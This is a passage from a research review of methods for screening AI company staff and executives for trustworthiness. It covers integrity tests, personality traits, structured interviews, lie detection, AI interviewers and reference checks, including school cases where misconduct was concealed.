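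Their criticism concerns how meta-analyses of hiring methods in general correct for a narrow range of scores. Researchers can measure how far hiring has narrowed the range only in predictive studies, which include the scores of all applicants as well as those hired. But about 80% of the studies in a typical meta-analysis are concurrent, meaning that they test existing staff. These staff were usually hired without taking the test, so the range of their scores has hardly narrowed. Applying the large correction from predictive studies to every study therefore raised the average validity estimate too far.

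Validity also varies considerably around the average of 0.31. Sackett and colleagues put the standard deviation of the true validity at 0.20, and estimate that validity would be below 0.05 in one setting in ten. By the same calculation, it would be above about 0.57 in another one in ten. A company that buys a test can't know in advance how valid the test will be in its own setting, and an AI company has too few known cases of serious misconduct to measure this itself.

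These estimates concern performance rather than trustworthiness. Sackett and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a study's ratings of overall performance take misconduct into account. The estimates do give employers a reason to add an integrity test to other methods. In a combination of six common methods for predicting performance, integrity tests would now get the second-largest weight, after structured interviews. But identifying the few people who would betray the company may account for little of the improvement in predicting who will be a good employee.

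### Honesty-Humility and the dark traits

General personality questionnaires are another way to measure honesty. One of the six broad traits in the HEXACO model of personality is Honesty-Humility, the tendency to be genuine and fair with other people. Its four narrower parts are Sincerity, Fairness, Greed Avoidance and Modesty. Sincerity and Fairness are close to honesty and restraint with power, two of the parts of trustworthiness.

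*Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model* (Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues, 2020) pooled 29 studies of the six HEXACO traits and misconduct at work. Honesty-Humility had the strongest correlation with misconduct, at −0.42 after correction, so people who described themselves as more honest reported less misconduct. Among its facets, the correlation was −0.52 for Fairness, −0.36 for Sincerity and −0.25 for Greed Avoidance. In a subset of nine studies, Fairness alone explained 19% of the variation in misconduct, and all six traits together explained 24%.

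These correlations look better than those for integrity tests, but most of the studies asked employees to report their own misconduct. The correlation for Fairness was also weaker when researchers measured personality and misconduct on separate occasions, as they would have to do to predict misconduct. Fairness is the tendency to avoid fraud and cheating, so it overlaps with the measure of misconduct almost by definition, and the answers people give about the two in one sitting are mostly redundant.

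Studies of the dark traits have similar findings and the same weakness. Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, pooled research on psychopathy at work covering 49,350 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, reports their finding that people who scored higher on psychopathy tended to perform their tasks worse, help colleagues less and engage in more counterproductive behaviour. A 2021 meta-analysis, *Portrait of a workplace deviant*, found that narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy together predict misconduct better than the five standard personality traits do alone.

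Researchers disagree about which dark trait matters most. *Portrait of a workplace deviant* puts Machiavellianism and psychopathy among the most important predictors. *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Boudreaux, Muller and Hall, 2026) reports that an earlier meta-analysis, from 2012, found narcissism the strongest predictor and psychopathy the weakest or least consistent. A board screening candidates for dark traits would have to choose which to weigh most heavily, and might reject different people depending on which meta-analysis it read.

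Boudreaux and colleagues ran a new study of about 700 American workers recruited online. Participants filled in two personality questionnaires and reported how often they had committed 11 kinds of misconduct. One questionnaire covered ordinary personality, and the other covered "derailers", tendencies such as attention-seeking or covert defiance that cause trouble at work, especially under stress. Together, the 18 scales explained between 8% and 16% of the differences in each kind of misconduct, equivalent to correlations of about 0.28 to 0.40. These figures probably overstate how well the scales would predict misconduct in new people, since the researchers fitted and tested them on the same sample. Three of the four researchers, including Boudreaux, work for Hogan Assessment Systems, whose questionnaires they were studying.

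The kind of misconduct closest to what an insider might do was misuse of information, which includes destroying or falsifying company records. Its strongest predictor was a scale for people who seem cooperative but quietly resist, with a correlation of 0.27. An AI company might find this link plausible, though these workers mostly reported minor acts and very few admitted to doing anything often.

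*Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026), a broader synthesis, bears on whether petty and serious dishonesty have a common source. It draws on more than 1,200 studies of aggression, theft, dishonesty and similar conduct, at work and elsewhere. Personality predicted such conduct mainly through combinations of traits, which fell into several groups associated with different forms of bad behaviour. These findings give some support to the idea that a person's misconduct at work and elsewhere has common causes, but they also suggest that a single integrity score groups together people who are dangerous in different ways.

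### Faking and coaching

All these questionnaires rely on people to describe themselves, and job applicants have a reason to make themselves look better. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) compared applicants with other people in 33 studies. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness, which puts the average applicant above about two-thirds of non-applicants. Some of that gap may be real, if conscientious people apply for more jobs. But the traits with the largest gaps varied by job, and were different for sales posts, for example. This suggests that applicants exaggerate whatever traits they think the employer wants.

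If all applicants exaggerate equally, their ranking doesn't change. Ones and colleagues found substantial validities among real applicants and inferred that faking doesn't destroy the tests' usefulness. But they also saw signs of faking. Overt tests correlated 0.99 with admissions of broad misconduct among employees but 0.46 among applicants, and the researchers suspected that applicants were hiding things.

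Their argument works for an employer who wants fewer thefts across thousands of staff, but it hardly applies to rare and capable deceivers. If 5 people among 5,000 faked their answers perfectly, the correlation across the whole group would barely change, and the test would still pass a validation study.

A 1996 experiment, *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking*, provided strong evidence that people can be coached to beat an overt test. Some participants answered normally, some tried to look good, and others received coaching for an overt test, a disguised one or both. The coaching consisted of simple rules for answering and advice on how to avoid being caught by scales meant to detect faking. An applicant today could get similar rules from a chatbot in a few minutes. This is one reason people who want to screen leaders for malevolence are looking for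 measures that don't depend on what candidates say about themselves.

### Differences between demographic groups

Average scores on integrity tests differ little between racial groups in the United States, which is a clear advantage over many other hiring tests. Sackett and colleagues report a gap of 0.10 standard deviations between Black and white test-takers, compared with 0.79 for tests of general mental ability. With a gap of 0.10, a company that refused access to the lowest-scoring 5% of white applicants would refuse about 6% of Black applicants at the same cutoff. *Pre-employment integrity testing across multiple industries*, a study of 2,456 job applicants in Israel, found no sign that the test disadvantaged applicants by sex, age or national origin.

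Differences between countries may cause more trouble. *Cross‐cultural validity of integrity assessments for lower‐level and higher‐level jobs* (2018) compared integrity test results from applicants to one global company in the United States, South Africa and Mexico. Applicants in the United States tended to score higher and admit to less misconduct. This could reflect differences in conduct, in how people read the questions, or in how freely they admit to things. AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world, so if they used one cut-off for everyone, they might turn away more people from some countries without knowing whether those people posed a greater risk.

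### Evidence on technical staff and managers

Most of the people in these studies had jobs very unlike those at an AI company. Ones and colleagues looked separately at highly complex jobs, where they had thought the tests might predict less well because able people could be better at faking answers and hiding misconduct. They found no such decline, and for misconduct the corrected validity was 0.68 in highly complex jobs, compared with 0.43 in simple ones. They speculated that people in complex jobs are supervised less and so have more chances to misbehave, which makes misconduct easier to measure.

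That is mildly encouraging for testing AI engineers, but the evidence is limited. The 0.68 comes from 21 results covering 2,246 people. It also mixes admissions with external measures, and a figure that high is typical of studies that rely on admissions. For job performance, only 11 results, covering 754 people, came from highly complex jobs.

Ones and colleagues also dispute the usual complaint about false positives. They argue that an employer with more applicants than jobs must turn away some honest people whatever method it uses, and that a valid test reduces the number. This is a good argument for testing applicants for technical jobs at AI companies, which can attract many candidates for each opening. It doesn't apply to engineers who already have access or to a founder who already runs the company, because without the test they would stay.

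None of these analyses gives a separate result for senior executives. The closest evidence comes from *Cross‐cultural validity of integrity assessments for lower‐level and higher‐level jobs*, which included a test for professional and managerial posts. Scores on that test were related to theft and other risky behaviour, but the applicants reported this behaviour themselves. The studies from 2025 and 2026 concern personality and misconduct among workers in general. A board that gave an integrity test to a candidate for chief executive would therefore be relying on results from shop staff and on self-reports from applicants for professional and managerial jobs.

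## Structured interviews and the detection of lies in conversation

Candidates rate themselves on a questionnaire, but in an interview they describe what they have done and someone else does the rating, so they have less control over the score. Nearly every employer already interviews people, and a board could easily add questions about integrity. But most research on interviews concerns job performance, and very little tests whether interviews predict misconduct. People are also poor at telling whether a stranger is lying.

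### How to build a structured interview

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions, and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) lists 15 features that add structure. The first is a job analysis, which identifies the situations that separate people who do the job well from people who do it badly. For the chief executive of an AI company, these might include telling the board about a failed safety test, or keeping a promise after a competitor's release has made that harder.

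The designer then turns each situation into a question, either about what the candidate did in a real situation of that kind (a past-behaviour question) or about what the candidate would do, usually in a dilemma (a hypothetical question). Interviewers agree about equally well on both kinds, with average reliabilities of 0.76 and 0.79 respectively.

Hypothetical questions have a weakness as a test of honesty, however, because a dishonest candidate can be very good at working out what an interviewer wants to hear. In *Why do situational interviews predict performance?*, Oostrom, Melchers and colleagues tested two explanations for why answers to such questions predict job performance. They tested whether people say what they intend to do, and whether some people are better at working out how they ought to behave, which helps them in the interview and later in the job. The results gave moderate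 support to the first explanation and full support to the second. An integrity interview should therefore rely mainly on questions about past behaviour, where a document or a former colleague might contradict the answer.

Interviewers score each answer against an anchored scale, which describes what a good, middling or poor answer contains. Ideally, several people score the answers independently and a formula combines their scores. Many interviews fall well short of this. The 104 interviews that Levashina and colleagues examined, from research published between 1997 and 2010, had on average about six of the 15 features. Two-thirds had anchored scales and 45% had more than one interviewer, but only 4% barred interviewers from discussing candidates between interviews. A board could easily adopt that last rule. Without it, directors who compare impressions after meeting a persuasive founder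 may form one shared opinion instead of several separate ones.

### An integrity question for an AI executive

The question below covers honesty and the keeping of commitments. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested whether the answers predict anything.

> Tell us about a time when you made a commitment about safety, security or quality, and keeping it became expensive. What had you promised, and to whom? What did you do, and what did you tell the people who were relying on you?

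| Score | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | The candidate kept the commitment at a real cost, or asked the people relying on it to release them before acting. They told those people the unflattering facts promptly. Others can confirm the main points. |
| 3 | The candidate kept part of the commitment, or changed it with internal approval. They told the people relying on it, but late or only when asked. Others can confirm some of the points. |
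| 1 | The candidate dropped or reinterpreted the commitment without telling the people relying on it, or misled them about the reason. |

Scores of 2 and 4 are for answers that fall in between. The scale measures conduct, not opinions about AI, so candidates who made sacrifices to keep a promise score equally well whether they promised to release a product on time or to hold it back. Interviewers should ask everyone the same follow-up questions, such as who else took part in the decision and what records exist. If a candidate has no example, interviewers should ask about a smaller promise before giving a low score. They should also make clear that they don't want confidential details, since revealing a former employer's secrets to get a better score is a reason to doubt a candidate's trustworthiness.

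For an insider, the question could instead be about a time when the candidate had access to data or systems they didn't need for their work. Candidates may learn either version in advance. Levashina and colleagues point out that websites publish particular companies' interview questions, and that structured interviews are more exposed to this because they use a small, fixed set of questions. A company that interviews hundreds of engineers would need to rotate its questions.

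### Validity for job performance

*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the best current estimate of the average validity of structured interviews, 0.42. That is the highest of any common hiring method, while unstructured interviews average only 0.19. In the earlier example of 200 employees split into halves, about 64 of the 100 higher scorers would be in the better half at a validity of 0.42, compared with 60 at 0.3.

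Structured interviews now rank first because the estimates for their main rivals fell further. In a 1998 summary, structured interviews and tests of general mental ability tied at 0.51, just behind work samples (tests in which candidates carry out part of the job) at 0.54. After Sackett and colleagues removed what they considered excessive corrections for a narrow range of scores, mental ability fell to 0.31 and work samples to 0.33. In a follow-up paper, they note that the top-ranked methods are mostly job-specific, and conclude that sampling how people behave on the job works better than measuring general traits.

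The validity of structured interviews varies widely around the average, from 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings. In the example of 200 employees, this means between 56 and 73 of the higher scorers would end up in the better half. Sackett and colleagues suggest several reasons for the variation, including careless design by some employers and differences in how studies measure performance. They note that a cautious employer might prefer a scored questionnaire about a person's life history, which has a slightly lower average validity of 0.38 but higher validity in weak settings. An AI company couldn't easily develop one for executives, because the scoring requires data on outcomes for many people in similar jobs.

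### Interviews as a test of integrity

All these figures concern overall job performance. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) analysed 245 correlations covering 86,311 people, with job performance, training performance and length of stay as the outcomes. An executive who skilfully misleads regulators may get excellent performance ratings until someone finds out, so an interview could predict performance with a validity of 0.42 without predicting honesty at all.

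Few studies have tested whether interviews predict misconduct. Levashina and colleagues cite one from 1997, by Hollwitz and Pawlowski, as evidence that structured interviews can predict ethical behaviour. Hollwitz's *Investigations of a structured interview for pre-employment integrity screening* (1998) compared two versions of an integrity interview with a written integrity test and with covert measures of theft. All three assessments mainly reflected conscientiousness, so an interview may add less to a written test than a board would hope. But they differed in how they related to the theft of information, the outcome closest to an engineer copying weights. Hollwitz warned that the findings might not apply elsewhere.

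*Enhancing Personality Assessment in the Selection Context* (Schröder, Heimann and colleagues, 2021) is a plan for a more direct test of interviews and has no results. The researchers planned to interview about 200 employed people in a simulated hiring process and rate them on Honesty-Humility, among other traits. The participants' supervisors would then report on their performance and misconduct. The researchers expected interviews to predict both better than questionnaires do, partly because inventing a past event while talking to an interviewer is mentally demanding. They also note that research on hiring has rarely used misconduct as an outcome.

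In one experiment that Levashina and colleagues describe, experienced interviewers rated undergraduates on several personality traits. When the students were told to answer honestly, the interviewers' ratings correlated with the students' descriptions of themselves at 0.43 for altruism and 0.32 for self-discipline. When the students answered as if they were applying for a job, they got higher ratings, and none of the correlations was significant. By contrast, *Structured Interviewing for OCB*, a 2004 study, found that participants could not raise their scores by faking in an interview about helping colleagues and the organisation beyond one's duties.

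*Effective Interview Practices for Accurately Assessing Counterproductive Traits* argues that unstructured interviews may show character better than structured ones, because candidates reveal more of themselves when they have more freedom. Levashina and colleagues found two experiments on the subject, which had opposite results. In one, interviewers' ratings matched candidates' self-descriptions better after an unstructured interview (0.61 against 0.50), and in the other, after a structured one (0.37 against 0.22). Since neither experiment measured misconduct, a board has no good reason to give up the proven advantages of structure. It could add an unstructured conversation at the end and score it separately.

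The evidence on executives comes mostly from ghSMART, a firm that assesses candidates for investors and boards. Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen (2008), in *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?*, studied its assessments of 316 candidates for chief executive. Professional interviewers spent about four hours discussing each candidate's life and career, then graded the candidate on 30 characteristics, including integrity. In companies bought by private equity firms, candidates with better grades for efficiency, persistence and similar qualities tended to succeed. Kaplan and his colleagues measured success by how the business performed, so the study doesn't show whether candidates with high integrity grades behaved better.

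A larger sample from the same firm raises doubt about what the integrity grade measures. In *Have CEOs Changed?*, Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen (2024) analysed 4,939 assessments, including 1,299 of candidates for chief executive. Candidates who got high grades on some traits tended to get high grades on the others, and the researchers interpret the common element as general ability. It could also be a halo effect, in which an interviewer impressed by a candidate's intellect gives them higher grades for everything else. If so, a brilliant but dishonest candidate would get too high a grade for integrity. About half of the candidates for chief executive got the job, so researchers could check their integrity grades against later court cases and regulatory penalties. This would test integrity interviews for executives much better than either study does.

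ghSMART told Kaplan and colleagues that candidates find it hard to keep up a false account for four hours, and that they know investors will check their references. This is plausible, but it comes from the company that sells the interviews. Kaplan and colleagues add that if candidates did manipulate their answers, the grades would contain more error and predict less, yet they do predict business success. That argument helps less with integrity, because the least honest candidates are probably the most willing to manipulate their answers.

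### Candidates who interview well

Almost all candidates try to influence how they come across. Levashina and colleagues found that self-promotion correlates at 0.26 with scores in structured interviews, more than flattery, excuses or smiling do. Structure reduces the effect of these tactics. An earlier meta-analysis they report found that verbal tactics correlate at 0.27 with ratings in loosely structured interviews and still correlate at 0.17 in highly structured ones.

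Candidates can promote themselves honestly by describing real achievements well, but in one study of undergraduates applying for jobs, most engaged in some deception, from embellishing their experience to hiding damaging facts. Candidates for internal promotion use these tactics less, probably because the interviewer can check their claims immediately. An AI company could therefore have people who know an engineer's work interview the engineer again before granting access to the weights.

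People low in Honesty-Humility are more willing to deceive an interviewer, according to *To Fake or Not to Fake*, and they embellish, invent and conceal more. Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) note that the abilities needed to fake well may also help people do the job, in which case an interview could predict performance just as well, or even better, when candidates fake. An employer hiring sales staff might not mind the faking, but in an interview meant to measure honesty, it gives high scores to the dishonest people the interview is supposed to identify.

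Paulhus, Westlake and colleagues (2013), in *Self-presentation style in job interviews*, found that narcissistic people got better ratings in simulated interviews, largely because they promoted themselves more. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, assessed 203 professionals whom their companies had picked for management training. Those with higher psychopathy scores got better ratings from their companies for charisma and presentation, but worse ones for responsibility and performance. These ratings came from ordinary work, so they are only indirect evidence about how psychopathic people do in interviews, but they suggest that colleagues who depend on someone's work can notice problems that a good presentation would hide.

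### How well people detect lies

People without training are only slightly better than chance at judging whether someone is lying, though many interviewers believe they can tell when a candidate is. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled research in which 24,483 people made such judgments without training or aids such as a polygraph. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear.

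Such accuracy is of almost no use when most people are honest. Suppose 10% of candidates lie in answer to a question. An interviewer with average skill would suspect 47% of the liars and 39% of the honest candidates, so only about 12% of the suspects would be lying, compared with 10% of all candidates.

Professionals are little better than lay people at detecting lies. In studies covering 16,537 people, accuracy averaged 55.5% among police officers, judges, psychologists and other professionals, and 54.2% among lay people. Neither experience nor confidence was related to accuracy. A director's decades of experience and confidence in their own judgment are therefore no reason to give extra weight to their view of a candidate's honesty.

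The main problem is that lies leave few visible traces. A large meta-analysis examined 158 possible signs of deception and found that most were unrelated to lying and the rest were generally weak. Avoiding eye contact is a poor sign of lying, although Levine (2018) reports that people all over the world believe liars do it. People judging whether someone is lying rely heavily on their general impression of the speaker. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found a correlation of 0.59 between seeming incompetent and being judged a liar. This favours executives with years of practice at sounding competent in front of investors and journalists, and it may make a brilliant but awkward engineer look like a liar while telling the truth.

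High stakes may make this worse. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. They suspect that honest people with a lot to lose can resemble the popular image of a liar. They also found that people detect lies better when they can hear the speaker than when they can only see them, so an interviewer should listen to the answer and pay little attention to fidgeting.

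In the typical study, according to *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, college students lie on instruction, often about their opinions or something they have just watched. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge already knew the speaker. The 54% figure therefore applies to a director meeting an outside candidate, but much less clearly to colleagues who have worked with an executive for years and can compare what the executive said with what happened.

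### Withholding evidence and raising mental load

Interviewers detect lies better by asking questions that a liar will find hard to answer than by looking for signs of lying. One technique is to ask for a full account of an event before revealing any evidence, because a liar who is unaware of the evidence is likely to contradict it. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic use of evidence during police interviews*, tested this with 82 police trainees, each of whom questioned a mock suspect. Trainees who had learned the technique judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others.

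That is a large improvement, but the technique works only if the interviewer has relevant evidence. A security team at an AI company might have logs showing that an engineer copied files one night, and could ask about that night's work before mentioning them. A board could do the same with a chief executive by asking how the company approved a model's release and then comparing the answer with the emails. Interviewers usually have much less evidence to withhold when they first interview an outside candidate. The technique also can't reveal how someone will behave in future.

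Interviewers can also try to make lying harder, for example by asking people to tell their story in reverse order or by asking questions they didn't expect. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) pooled studies of such methods and reported 71% accuracy, compared with 56% for ordinary interviews. Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) re-examined the same studies and argued that weaknesses in the comparisons had exaggerated the benefit. A candidate for chief executive might object to recounting a merger backwards. Unexpected questions are easy to add and worth including, but a board shouldn't count on 71% accuracy.

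### AI interviewers and AI judgements of honesty

AI can now conduct a structured interview by itself. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the largest test so far, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an AI voice interviewer, a human recruiter or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers, and the number still in the job after a month was 17% higher. Their interview transcripts also contained more information relevant to hiring.

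An AI interviewer asks every candidate the same questions, doesn't tire, and doesn't discuss candidates with other interviewers, so it could provide much of the structure that human interviews lack. But staying in a job for a month is very different from being honest. Sackett and colleagues observed in 2023 that automatically scored interviews still lacked the body of validity evidence that older methods have. Automation also has little benefit for hiring executives, because a company interviews very few of them.

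Evidence that AI can judge honesty is weaker. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had an AI model judge whether people were lying in 12 experiments. It identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, because it judged most speakers to be lying. At those rates, if 10% of candidates were lying, only about 11% of those it flagged as liars would be lying. But when speakers described their feelings about friends, it judged most of them truthful.

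The model in those experiments is several generations old, and current models may do better, but even a more capable model can't detect a lie that leaves no trace in a person's voice or words. AI is more promising for checking a candidate's account against documents, since it can compare a four-hour transcript with thousands of emails and public statements and list the contradictions for a person to investigate. If the candidate were an AI company's chief executive, the company's own model would be a poor choice, because the chief executive has authority over how the company trains it.

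## Reference checks and the judgement of former colleagues

An interviewer meets a candidate for a few hours, while a former colleague may have worked with them for years. The colleague has seen what the candidate did when a project was failing, and may know whether the candidate told the board the truth about it. Former subordinates have been under the candidate's power and can say whether the candidate used it with restraint. Most reference checks make little use of this knowledge because the candidate chooses the referees.

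### What references predict

More than 90% of employers check references (Walsh, Heighton and Dingens, *What should I say?*, 2023), but researchers have largely neglected the subject. Hedricks, Rupayana and colleagues searched a database of psychology research from 1900 to 2016 for titles about reference checks and found only five peer-reviewed empirical articles (*Content of Qualitative Feedback Provided During Structured, Confidential Reference Checks*, 2018).

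The usual figure for how well reference checks predict job performance is a correlation of 0.26, which Hunter and Hunter averaged from only 10 correlations in 1984. In the earlier example of 200 employees, about 58 of the 100 with better references would be in the better-performing half, compared with 64 of the 100 who did better in structured interviews.

A structured reference check asks every referee the same questions about the candidate's past work and scores the answers the same way. Taylor and colleagues (2004) studied a structured telephone check for entry-level customer service jobs. Its scores correlated at 0.25 with job performance, or 0.36 after correcting for imperfect measurement and a narrow range of people. The 0.26 may come from different kinds of jobs, so comparing the figures can't show how much the structure helped.

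Online checks collect ratings from several referees at once. In the system that Hedricks and colleagues describe, a candidate typically names five people, who each rate about 26 specific behaviours and list the candidate's main strengths and areas for improvement. The employer sees the results but not the referees' contact details. An earlier study of this system, by Hedricks, Robie and Oswald (2013), found that the ratings predicted supervisors' later evaluations and which employees would leave involuntarily, but not which would resign.

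Involuntary departure is the closest any of these studies came to measuring misconduct, but it also includes people who lost their jobs for poor work. SkillSurvey (2022), which sells the system, says its ratings correlate with lower first-year "turnover for cause". That would be more relevant, but it is a seller's claim, and "cause" need not mean dishonesty. None of the studies used theft, fraud or another specific kind of misconduct as the criterion, and none of the results is specific to senior executives.

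### Why most references are good

Nearly everyone can find a referee who will praise them. *Automated Online Reference Checks* (2021) analysed 354 references for 181 candidates, collected through a different company's system. On a nine-point scale, supervisors rated candidates' performance at 8.37 on average, and friends and relatives rated it at 8.83. A supervisor's rating one standard deviation below the average was still about 7.5. The paper also cites research in which referees who disliked a person rated them more accurately than referees who liked them, although both knew the person equally well. Letting candidates choose their referees therefore tends to exclude some of the most accurate ones.

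A good reference is weak evidence of trustworthiness when most candidates can produce one. Suppose that 95% of trustworthy candidates for an executive post can produce good references, and that 75% of would-be abusers can too. If 10% of candidates are would-be abusers, as in the earlier executive case, good references lower the chance that a candidate is one only to about 8%. Bad references raise it to about 36%, but only 7% of candidates would have them.

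Referees may also fear a defamation claim. In many US states, qualified privilege protects employers who honestly give factual information about a former employee. Walsh and colleagues tested whether reassurance makes referees more open. They asked 420 supervisors to imagine giving a reference for the employee they least liked working with, and to report how often that person was rude at work. Some supervisors read that the applicant had consented, some that the law protected honest answers, and some that the applicant wouldn't see what they wrote. Others read a combination of these or none.

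No single reminder reduced supervisors' fear or led them to report more rudeness. Supervisors reported the most rudeness when they read about both confidentiality and legal protection, but the effect was small and the evidence for it weak. Their fear of a lawsuit averaged 1.85 on a five-point scale, and their fear of a quarrel with the applicant 2.34. Real referees may worry more, because the references in the study were imaginary and couldn't lead to either. Fear of a quarrel may be especially strong in frontier AI, where a few companies employ most of the specialists and a referee may later work with the candidate again, or for them.

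### Teachers who moved on with good references

An employer that would rather lose a problem employee quietly than report them may give them a positive reference, as some American schools have done. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, examined 15 cases in which schools had hired or kept people with histories of sexual misconduct (*Selected Cases of Public and Private Schools That Hired or Retained Individuals*, 2010). In four of these cases, schools let teachers leave without facing discipline, and in three of those four, school officials also gave them positive references.

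One Connecticut district made a teacher resign for viewing pornography on a school computer, and an administrator then told another district that they would rehire him "without reservation". The second district also forced him out, under an agreement that promised him a letter of recommendation. A third district hired him, and a court later convicted him of sexually assaulting two students there.

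The officials had reasons for acting this way. One told GAO that dismissing a teacher could cost up to $100,000 even when the evidence was overwhelming. Others said that, under some separation agreements, anything less than a positive reference might lead to a lawsuit. A quiet resignation also protected the district's own students sooner, but put students elsewhere at risk.

GAO picked its cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how common the practice is. *He Was Fired for Sexually Harassing Students* (McDede and Simon, 2026) identified 67 cases since 2019 in which California let educators keep their licences after school districts found they had committed sexual harassment or other misconduct. Other schools hired at least 14 of these educators.

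Some agreements require evidence to be destroyed. Zimmerman's *Catching the Trash*, an advocacy report that blames teachers' unions for much of the problem, describes a Wisconsin district that agreed in 2005 to destroy all records of the issue behind a teacher's resignation. Agreements can also conceal allegations against senior staff. K-12 Dive reports that a former deputy chief of staff of New York City's education department had signed a non-disclosure agreement with an earlier employer, which would have kept the city from discovering the allegations that led to his forced resignation.

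In 2015 Congress told states to ban schools from helping an employee find a new job when there is probable cause to believe that the employee committed sexual misconduct with a minor, but it left the details to the states. *Study of State Policies to Prohibit Aiding and Abetting Sexual Misconduct* (Anderson, Spector and colleagues, 2022) found that as of October 2020 only 18 states required current or former employers to disclose information such as allegations, investigations and resignations. Twenty states banned some ways of suppressing this information, but only six of them banned suppressing it through confidentiality or non-disclosure agreements. Sixteen states required only a criminal background check, which is unlikely to reveal that someone resigned over alleged misconduct if they were never charged.

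Governments are still trying to make these rules work. Maine passed a law after an educator who had resigned following sexual harassment accusations was hired at another school, and then another (Duggan and Board, *A Maine educator resigned after sexual harassment accusations and got hired*, 2026). In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Education opened investigations into 20 school districts over their handling of staff misconduct. Since 2025 California has required schools to ask applicants' previous employers about serious misconduct, but it set no clear penalty for schools that don't. In August 2026 its legislature unanimously passed a bill under which administrators could lose their credentials (McDede, *California Lawmakers Pass Bill to Punish Administrators Who Fail to Vet Teachers*, 2026).

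An AI company that forces out an engineer for copying files, or an executive for misleading the board, has similar reasons to keep quiet, and these school laws don't apply to it. The next employer may hear only the dates of employment.

### How well people judge themselves and one another

*Automated Online Reference Checks* reports that studies of job performance repeatedly find supervisors' ratings to be the most valid, followed by co-workers' ratings and then self-ratings. In many occupations people rate themselves higher than their colleagues do, and the gap is widest among those whom colleagues rate poorly. But Roberts, Campbell and colleagues (2013) collected self-ratings and colleagues' ratings for 1,026 British doctors and found that most rated themselves lower than their colleagues did. This may be because the doctors were modest or because their colleagues were generous.

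Which view is more accurate also depends on the trait. In a 2010 study, the psychologist Simine Vazire found that friends judged people's intelligence and creativity better than the people themselves did, while people were better judges of their own anxiety. She argued that anxiety is hard for others to see, whereas vanity distorts people's view of qualities they would like to have. Honesty is one of those qualities, so colleagues may judge it better than the person does, although they can't take into account lies they never discovered.

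A rater's position also affects their judgement. *The mini-PAT as a multi-source feedback tool for trainees*, a paper on assessing trainee psychiatrists, reports that senior doctors and nurses are more critical of junior doctors than peers are. A chief executive has no senior colleagues except the board, which sees only part of their work. Subordinates see much more, but they have good reason to be polite while they still work for the executive. People who have left are freer to speak, unless they have signed an agreement not to, or hold shares whose value depends on the company's reputation.

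### References from people the candidate did not choose

The best evidence for choosing referees independently comes from a study of British doctors whose performance had caused concern. Archer and McAvoy (2011), in *Factors that might undermine the validity of patient and multi-source feedback*, compared ratings from colleagues the doctors nominated with ratings from colleagues nominated by the body that had referred the doctors for assessment. When both groups were counted, 28% of the doctors scored below satisfactory, compared with 50% when only the referring body's nominees were counted. Patients were much less critical, rating only one doctor below average.

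The referring body already had concerns and may have picked critics, so the higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate. *The mini-PAT as a multi-source feedback tool for trainees* cites several other studies which found that letting doctors choose their raters didn't necessarily bias the results. Both findings could be right, because an ordinary doctor has little reason to avoid particular colleagues, while a doctor in trouble may have several reasons to. The main purpose of assessing trustworthiness is to find people like the doctor in trouble.

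A board considering a candidate for an executive role could hire an outside interviewer to speak confidentially with about a dozen people whom the candidate didn't name. The interviewer would use old organisation charts to list everyone who reported to the candidate in the past ten years, including those who left, and choose some at random. They would add a few known opponents, such as a co-founder who left after a dispute or a safety manager whom the candidate overruled. The candidate could suggest names and warn about grudges, but could not veto anyone. Nobody has tested whether this procedure predicts misconduct.

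Before the interviews, the candidate would sign a release that allows former colleagues to speak and gives up any claim over honest answers. Fourteen of the states that Anderson and colleagues examined require applicants for school jobs to authorise past employers to disclose information. The candidate can't cancel an agreement that a former employer wants to enforce, so the board should also ask that employer for a waiver. If the employer refuses, the board should record that evidence is missing and not treat the silence as a good reference.

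Questions should be specific, because referees often avoid naming a person's faults when asked open-ended ones. Walsh and colleagues recommend asking how often someone did particular things, compared with others in the same position. For an AI executive, useful questions include whether the candidate ever told the referee something that turned out to be false, and what happened to people who brought the candidate bad news. For each answer, the interviewer should establish what the referee saw personally, when it happened and who else was there.

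An angry witness may still be telling the truth, since the people a candidate treated worst have the most reason to be angry. The interviewer should therefore give little weight to a witness's general opinion and look for a document or an unconnected person to confirm the events the witness describes. Witnesses should disclose lawsuits against the candidate, jobs with competitors and any contact with other witnesses. To guard against an organised campaign, the interviewer should count separate events, because five people repeating one story may add nothing to the first account. Selecting witnesses at random also helps, since organised critics can't choose themselves. The interviewer can still listen to volunteers if the report identifies them as such.

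References from people who worked with the candidate at different times and places are more informative than references from a group of friends, because their ratings are likely to be less correlated. By the earlier formula for combining measures, six ratings with a validity of 0.2 each would have a combined validity of about 0.26 if they correlate at 0.5 with one another, and about 0.35 if they correlate at 0.2.

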